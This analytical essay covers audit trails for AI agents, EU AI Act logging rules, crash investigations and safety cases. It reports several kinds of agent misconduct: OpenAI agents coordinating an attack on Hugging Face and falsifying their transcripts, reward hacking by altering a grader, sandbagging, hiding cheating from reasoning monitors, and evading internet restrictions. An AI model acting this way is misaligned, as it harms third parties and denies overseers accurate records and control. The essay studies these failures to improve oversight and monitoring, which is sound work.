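Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder stores a model's proposed action but not its written reasoning. They argue that the reasoning varies in form between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that some developers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

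Leaving the model's reasoning out of the audit trail seems too strict to me where contracts and privacy law allow a company to keep it. Stored reasoning shows that the model produced those words before it acted, and an investigator can check its factual statements. If the agent wrote that the lamp arrived on 20 August, the courier's records will show whether it did. The reasoning can also reveal something no other record would. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning about a benchmark problem mentioned the software release that contained the answer.

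An investigator should give more weight to reasoning that reveals a fault than to reasoning that justifies an action, because training encourages models to produce plausible justifications. Training can also make a model's reasoning less likely to reveal faults. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

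Other parts of the audit trail give a court or regulator firmer evidence of why a decision was made. They record the rule the agent applied, the information it had, and the reasons the head of customer service gave when she approved the agent for refunds of up to 200 euros.

### Work passed between agents

Delegation makes it harder to find the person responsible. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The service returns confidential data. If B's log contains only the call, investigators can identify B but not A or whoever gave A the task.

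Suppose the refund agent asks a courier company's agent to collect a returned table, and the courier charges the shop 90 euros for express collection. The shop insists it asked for the standard service. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the courier's log entry would record which agent made the request, what that agent was allowed to order, and a hash of the request as it appears in the shop's log. If the shop later changed "express" to "standard" in its log, the hash would no longer match. The courier would also need a signed authorisation from the shop, because otherwise it could invent a request.

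Companies may not want to show each other their full logs, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest that they keep the confidential contents to themselves and exchange signed references to particular entries, with hashes and a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor could then confirm that two companies' records are consistent, but would still need access to the contents to learn what either agent had done.

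An audit trail needs to record where information came from as well as who delegated to whom. In the earlier example of an email that tricked one agent into requesting a payment from another, the chain of requests leads back to a user who only wanted a summary. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish the path that authority took from the path that information took. An investigator needs to know that the user permitted only reading and that the request to pay came from a stranger's email.

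Some outcomes can't be traced to a single chain of actions. If three agents each order 40 chairs because they read the same outdated stock list, the audit trail can show what each one did, but not how to divide the blame. Bovens described this problem of many hands in human organisations, and it remains even when every action is recorded.

### Storage and privacy

The protective layers themselves add little delay or storage. On mostly simulated workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. If each refund involved ten events, the shop's 20,000 refunds a year would take up about 100 megabytes. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, too short for a customer to notice, for a system that also checks each action before it happens. Photographs and long conversations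 would take up much more space than the hashes, and a second record can roughly double the total. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues needed an outside record 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, but the version they stored was 2.78 times the size of those logs.

Privacy is the harder problem, because a recorder that copies every message will store a customer's card number if she types it into one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, passwords and private records to people who don't need to see them, and recommends limits on who may read the logs, for what purpose and for how long. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that a system could remove sensitive details or keep only a summary. The shop should remove card numbers before it calculates any hash, because removing them later would break the chain.

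European law sometimes requires personal data to be deleted, which seems to conflict with keeping a record that nobody may alter. One solution is to store the personal data encrypted outside the chain and put only its hash in the chain. In the design of Bindschaedler and colleagues, each event has its own key, so the operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. The operator can also destroy the keys to a batch of events, which makes their contents unreadable while the chain can still be verified. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this always satisfies data protection law.

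A hash can also reveal personal data. Someone who has the hash of a phone number can hash every possible phone number until one matches. Engineers prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before they hash it and keeping that number secret.

Destroying data also destroys evidence, so a company has to estimate how long disputes are likely to keep arising and retain its records for at least that long. European law will set a minimum retention period for some systems.

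### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes logging duties on high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The refund agent probably isn't one of them, but software that ranks job applicants usually is. Three articles of the Act matter most here:

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
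|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Both retention periods must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change them. If an employer uses hiring software on the vendor's servers, the vendor may control most of the logs. Six months may also be too short, because an applicant who learns a year after applying that the software had been marking down older people could find that the record of her application no longer exists.

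According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, the logs must help companies detect risks, follow the system's performance after sale, and monitor its use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires logs to record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. These requirements come much closer to an audit trail than the general duty, which is only that systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". As Zhao notes, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. It doesn't require hash chains either, so a harness that kept the only record of its own actions might comply.

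These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those for hiring, credit and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

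The delay gives standards bodies time to fill in the details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two standards meant to work together, an international one on AI logging (ISO/IEC 24970) and a European one written for Article 12 (EN 18229-1). In late September 2026, the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was awaiting approval, according to Zhao. VDE's summary of an earlier draft of the international standard says that logs should cover errors, retries and human interventions, but companies may choose their own format. A company building a hiring system this autumn therefore has no finished standard to follow, and Article 12 does not require it to arrange for a second record.

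## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

To support her claim about records, Bryson wrote in November 2018 that after every death caused by a "driverless" car, the world had known within a week what the car perceived, how it interpreted the sensor readings, and why it acted as it did. She regretted that not all AI was built to this standard. Her example can be checked against Uber's crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 and Tesla's in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019.

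### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Police released video from the car within days. Viewers could see Herzberg appear out of the darkness moments before the impact, but could not see how the software had classified her. Investigators from the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later went to the site at the same hour and could see considerably further than the video suggested. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

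The agency's final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the way |
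| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path, but the software holds off braking for a second |
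| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. Its designers had also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car travelled about 19 metres during the one-second delay, which Uber's engineers had built in because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

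These details make it possible to work out what a better design could have done. The car was 74 metres (243 feet) from the collision point 3.9 seconds before impact. Under Uber's own limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

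The NTSB published a preliminary report on 24 May 2018, 67 days after the crash that killed Herzberg. Fortune (2018) reported its main findings: the sensors had detected her about six seconds before impact, the software had determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, and the car's automatic emergency braking was disabled. The agency's detailed findings, released in early November 2019, showed that the software had not recognised her as a jaywalking pedestrian (KPBS, 2019). The NTSB adopted the final report on 19 November, 20 months after she died. When Bryson wrote her essay, the public knew roughly what the car had detected, but it would be another year before they learned why it kept losing track of her.

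A camera inside the car showed that the operator had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and it had no formal safety plan for its testing.

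The investigation depended on Uber, which supplied the driving data and a playback of the sensor recordings. But the NTSB has a legal mandate to investigate, and it decided which questions to ask. It doesn't assign blame, and American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a court has to establish the facts itself.

Another death before 2018 is a more serious problem for Bryson's statement. In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, failed to detect a truck. More than a year later, an NTSB employee told a meeting that the agency's data confirmed this failure but "was not sufficient to let us know why" (*We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, Issues in Science and Technology).

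### Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour, with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he had dropped his phone and was bending down to look for it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car recorded the same kind of data as a driverless car, though it was not strictly driverless because Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching the road.

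Electrek (2025), a news site often critical of Tesla, reported forensic evidence that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had put its video and other data into a single file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla and asked for the data. Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete file. In an April 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) found that Tesla had possessed it.

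The plaintiffs had found the data without Tesla's help. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how a self-described hacker decoded a chip from the wrecked car. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's reference to it and leaves the data in place. The plaintiffs used the data to make a video showing what the car had detected before the crash, and at what distances.

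Tesla's lawyer admitted that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything. According to ITC.ua, he said Tesla had believed it didn't have the data and then discovered that it did. Even if that is true, the plaintiffs needed years and a hacker's help to get a file that had reached Tesla within minutes. If the car had also sent the file's hash to an independent body, they could have proved from the start that the file existed.

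On 1 August 2025, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). CBT News reports that the jury found the company 33% responsible for the crash and that $200 million of the total was punitive damages. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, and that it asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Judge Beth Bloom denied the request in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

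Tesla appealed, and in July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed briefs supporting it. The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

Both cars recorded what investigators needed, so Bryson could fairly say they were built as she described. But she wrote that the world had known within a week, and in both cases the company had the data long before the public did. In Tempe, an agency with legal authority obtained the data and took 20 months to publish its full analysis. In Key Largo, the people who needed the data had to get it from the company they were suing.

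### The evidence from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took at least a week from the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

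OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings on 26 August, six weeks after the attack ended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They analysed this material using AI models, and OpenAI provided the usage, worth roughly $400,000 at customer prices, for free. OpenAI did not pay them for the investigation.

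Investigators need to know how a company selected the evidence it gives them. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search favours agents that did something recognisably wrong, so it is a poor guide to how many others took part or what they were doing. After the investigators raised this problem, OpenAI used a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set.

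Wijk and colleagues then checked how complete the new set was. They chose 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and an unknown number ended early. The agents had also communicated in places that the investigators' copy of the message board did not cover.

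The investigators found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These falsifications were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

Investigators could check some facts against other sources. OpenAI said that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face reported that it cut off access that day, and the agents' transcripts were consistent with both accounts. This agreement between the attacker's records and the victim's is stronger evidence than either alone, because Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI.

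### Who set the terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, or their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence.

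OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators had agreed in advance that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

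METR had published its own account of what a thorough investigation requires shortly before this one began. The Decoder's summary makes a comparison possible:

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
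| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Critics objected that three people had too little time and too narrow a scope. Some argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the same people back. In their view, the company got good publicity from an outside investigation without the scrutiny. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn once they learned that important events lay outside the agreed dates. Another wanted AI companies to submit to investigations like the NTSB's, either voluntarily or by law.

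Wijk and colleagues reply that OpenAI was forthcoming, shared more data when they asked, and invited them back twice. They stand by their conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent. They also acknowledge a conflict of interest, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions.

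This admission makes the report more credible about what the agents did, but it also supports the critics' main complaint. The findings about the agents, many of them embarrassing to OpenAI, rest on a large body of evidence. The report is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's own conduct, because the company excluded the questions that would have tested it. In Tempe, comparable questions about Uber's staffing and safety plans produced some of the most important findings. Still, refusing the terms would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. If outsiders had a permanent right of access, they would not have to make that choice after every incident.

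### Reading the transcripts

The investigators had too much evidence to read. There were 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to millions of tokens. If the average were only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript. Reading them all would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years.

The messages were also hard to understand. Agents wrote in long strings of capital letters and abbreviations, and gave themselves names based on their tasks. The investigators at first thought one such name, PHASEONE, meant a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent.

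They therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One AI reviewer left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

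More subtly, the reviewers tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project with a harmless-looking description. The first AI reviewer did not say plainly that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents had approved it.

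GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, as about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another company would reduce this risk, although different models can still share blind spots.

### How well AI reviewers do

The political scientists Hall and Thompson have since tested AI reviewers on transcripts from METR that people had already labelled (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026). They looked at two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means cheating to get a good score on a task. For example, OpenAI's o3 model once changed the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, perhaps to avoid appearing dangerous.

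A reviewer that flags more transcripts can catch more misbehaviour, but will also flag more innocent transcripts. Hall and Thompson therefore compared reviewers at a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning each wrongly flagged 5 of every 100 innocent transcripts. At that rate, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

The figure for sandbagging may not carry over to real cases, because researchers typically create examples of it by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without instructions might leave different traces. Hall and Thompson also found that two leading models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, though they might have complied with a different prompt.

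Even an 80% detection rate can produce mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an AI company has a million transcripts, and 1 in 1,000 contains sandbagging:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,750 | 949,250 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 50,750 alarms are real, or about 1 in 63. The reviewer is not at fault, because innocent transcripts outnumber guilty ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. At the same detection rate, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% or lower for at least half the alarms to be real.

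The review still reduces reading by 95%. If a person needs half an hour to check a transcript, checking every alarm takes about 25,000 hours, compared with 500,000 for the whole collection. That might be worthwhile for a company looking for the worst cases, but it would not be enough for one that must find every case, because 200 remain in the unchecked transcripts.

A second AI reviewer could examine the flagged transcripts. If its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's, only about 2,500 false alarms would remain, along with 640 real alarms, so about one in five would be real. But the company would miss 360 cases instead of 200. If both reviewers made the same mistakes, the second would remove no false alarms.

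Hall and Thompson think that AI reviewers are already extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, which does not require catching every case. This works best when the misbehaviour is fairly common. In the example, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 5.1% would add 999 false alarms, more than all the real ones, so the company couldn't estimate how much sandbagging there was from the number of alarms alone. People would have to read a random sample of the flagged transcripts, and in 1,000 of them they should find about 16 real cases, enough for a rough estimate.

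After a known incident, a much higher proportion of the reviewer's alarms are real. If half of 1,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and the reviewer detects 80% of it and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts, it raises 400 real alarms and 25 false ones. An incident involving many agents is also harder to miss. A reviewer with an 80% chance of detecting each of ten misbehaving agents would miss all ten about once in 10 million cases, if its mistakes were independent. The mistakes might not be independent, since agents that work together may hide their actions in the same way.

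The refund shop's problem is more manageable. It pays 20,000 refunds a year, and at the error rate it tolerates, 20 of them are wrong. An AI reviewer that performed as well on refunds as the best ones did on sandbagging would flag 16 of those 20, along with 999 correct refunds. A clerk who spent five minutes on each flagged refund would need about 85 hours a year, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to check every refund.

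## Documentation and safety cases

A transcript or log entry records a single event, such as the refund agent paying 45 euros for a cracked lamp. Companies also write documents that make general claims about a system, for example that it pays at most 1 wrong refund in 1,000. A record is wrong if it misreports the event, but a general claim can be wrong even if the company reported every test honestly, because the next thousand customers may be unlike the ones in the tests.

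*From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, by Williams, Cloete and colleagues, distinguishes information that a system's operators have to provide ("push") from information that someone has to seek out to understand or challenge a decision ("pull"). Published documents are mostly pushed, while people usually have to ask for logs. A rejected job applicant may therefore have only the company's general claims to help her decide whether to ask for the records of her own case.

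### Four kinds of document

| Document | Subject | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The training data | Whether the data resembles the cases the system will meet |
| Model card | A trained model | What the model is for, how its developer tested it, and how results differ between groups |
| System card | A model together with its safeguards | Which dangers the developer tested for and what it found |
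| Technical file | A high-risk system under the EU AI Act | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements |

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, listing its operating limits and test results. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for training data in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Their datasheet records who collected the data and why, how they labelled it, whether the people in it consented, and which uses to avoid. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men. Anyone who read that in a datasheet could have predicted problems before testing the tool.

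Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards a year later. One of their examples is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card breaks the results down by age and sex, and shows that an unusually large share of the older men the program classified as smiling were not smiling. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this.

AI laboratories publish system cards with their major models, and some cards are more than a hundred pages long. Publication has mostly been voluntary. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report.

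A frank system card does not oblige its publisher to act on the problems it describes. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi describes the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "screaming that things are horribly wrong", yet OpenAI released the model. David Robinson, the card's lead writer, resigned in the autumn. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and he blames culture more than missing rules. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

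### The technical file

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a technical file before selling it and to keep the file up to date. Under Annex IV, the file must include the system's intended purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from, how accurate the system is for particular groups of people, and what could foreseeably go wrong. Test reports must be dated and signed by the people responsible, which helps investigators and is rare in system cards.

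The provider must give the file to regulators on request but does not have to publish it. The provider must keep the file for ten years, whereas the minimum for logs is six months. Eight years after a hiring system goes on sale, a regulator could therefore still read the provider's claim that the system treats older applicants fairly, but the logs that might contradict that claim could have been deleted.

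### Records of how a system was built

Bryson also wants companies to record how they develop a system, including who changed which code or data, when and why. Programmers already do part of this with version control software such as Git. Every change they save carries a name, a time and a short description, and the history forms a hash chain. The chain protects what programmers enter, but a description may be as uninformative as "fix bug", and Git accepts any name a programmer types into its settings unless she signs her changes cryptographically.

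A learned component needs a history of its training data as well as its code, because the same code trained on different data produces a different model. Suppose the refund agent starts refusing scuffed shoes in October that it would have accepted in September. A manager can see that the agent has changed, but to find out why, she needs a record linking each version to the examples it was trained on. That record might show that on 3 October an engineer added 40 cases decided by an unusually strict clerk, and she can then ask the engineer why he chose that clerk.

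The European Commission's expert group, as Williams and colleagues quote it, defined traceability as the ability to track a system's "data, development and deployment processes". Joshua Kroll asked for more in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), where he argued that records must establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does.

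The loss of an Ariane 5 rocket shows that documenting a decision may not be enough to warn the people who later reuse the code. According to the official inquiry, the engineers who wrote the original software had identified seven numbers that might become too large for their format. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one whose overflow later destroyed the rocket, because they had reasoned that those three would stay small enough. The inquiry found no reference to this reasoning in the source code. It was recorded in the project's documents, but there were so many that an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it.

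### How much companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest regular measure of company disclosure. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how it built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The first edition, in 2023, covered 10 companies, and the best scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

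*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies and reports an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and the other twelve averaged about 35. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that these two disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

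Some of the fall comes from changes to the Index. The researchers added harder indicators in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, so a company could have lost points without becoming more secretive. How they gathered information also varied by company. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose reports the researchers wrote. A company that submits its own report can add information it had never published, which probably helps its score.

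Selling to businesses may lead AI companies to disclose more. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, labour and computing power behind their models. IBM alone could account for much of that gap. Still, a bank can refuse to buy a model until the vendor answers its questions, which gives it leverage that someone using a free chatbot lacks.

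The Index rewards disclosure whether the news is good or bad, and its researchers do not check that what a company discloses is true.

Smaller developers' documents have similar gaps. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in 2024. About three-quarters had a section on how the model was trained, but sections on limitations and test results each appeared in fewer than a fifth. Developers mostly recorded what they already knew from building the model. They tended to omit the sections buyers need most, which would have required more testing or admitting weaknesses.

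### A safety case for the refund agent

Unlike these documents, a safety case has to explain why its contents should persuade anyone that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and industries such as nuclear power use them too.

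A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. Whoever writes one first has to decide what the claim is about. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world they count as the system, usually the parts they control. If they draw it too narrowly, they will miss risks that are their responsibility. The refund shop should therefore include the employee who handles requests the agent refers to a person.

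The shop's main claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe to handle refunds of up to 200 euros this winter. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund exceeds 200 euros | A proof about the payment tool's code | The agent has no other way to pay |
| At most 1 refund in 1,000 is wrong | 2,995 test cases without a wrong refund | The test cases resemble this winter's requests |
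| The agent cannot read stored card data | The list of its permissions | The order records it can open contain no card numbers |
| Requests outside the agent's limits get a proper decision | 300 such requests in tests, all referred to a person | The person reads them |

The evidence is weakest in the last row. The tests showed that the agent refers these requests, but the shop has no evidence about what happens next. Suppose a manager looks at the timestamps and finds that the employee cleared 400 referrals in two hours on Monday, or one every 18 seconds. The employee can't have read the customers' messages and looked at their photographs in that time.

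If the shop is 95% confident in each of the four assumptions, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 81%. If its confidence in the last one falls to 50%, the chance falls to about 43%, and testing more refunds would not fix that. The percentages are guesses, but they give the manager a reason to spend her next week on the referrals. She could hire a second employee and have someone decide a random sample of the referrals again, to see whether the answers agree. A model card for the agent could include all the same test results without showing this problem.

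### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Those involved had treated the work as a paperwork exercise because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of flying.

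The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the format encourages people to look for evidence that a system is safe, because their job is to argue that it is, and they will usually find some. She would have them look for ways the system could cause an accident instead. Haddon-Cave kept the idea of a safety case but proposed calling it a "risk case", and wanted it short and easy to understand.

Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can be required to record their doubts. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask them to write down and answer "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim or its argument might be wrong. "The employee may not read the referrals" would be a defeater in the shop's safety case. Defenders also reply that an outsider should try to find flaws in the argument.

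The Nimrod safety case had some form of both recorded doubts and independent review. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards marked "open" and about 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that it supported BAE's work without checking it properly. Recording a doubt achieves little if the project can continue without resolving it, and an outside adviser has to read the case and be willing to reject it.

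Even a bad safety case can help hold people accountable afterwards. This one did not protect the crew, but it listed the hazards and the state of each one, so Haddon-Cave could establish what people had left undone. He criticised ten of them by name.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, soon after pausing training of its most capable models because an agent had got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI proposed using safety cases well before deployment. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the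 rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include storing transcripts where nobody can overwrite them and hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that the model does not learn to disguise it. They do not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

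OpenAI addresses the Nimrod problem through its approval rules, which 卜 describes in detail in a Chinese-language account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone other than the safety case's author must look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk separately and write a dissent, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new security flaw or other discovery may invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

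On paper, this is much stronger than what the Nimrod had, because an unanswered doubt can stop the work. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He expects reviewers under heavy pressure to approve models to rely on unprincipled judgement, so that companies continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". He also objects that safety-case-based pacing blocks only dangerous deployments, while thieves could still steal an undeployed model. OpenAI's plan applies during training, so it partly avoids this objection.

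His first objection is harder to answer. The shop knows what a wrong refund is and can count how many it makes. Anyone writing a safety case for a frontier model has to argue that the model won't try to escape its developer's control, and a model that recognises tests may pass all of them. The system boundary is also hard to draw. If OpenAI had written a separate safety case for each of its agents in June, it could have missed the message boards through which hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

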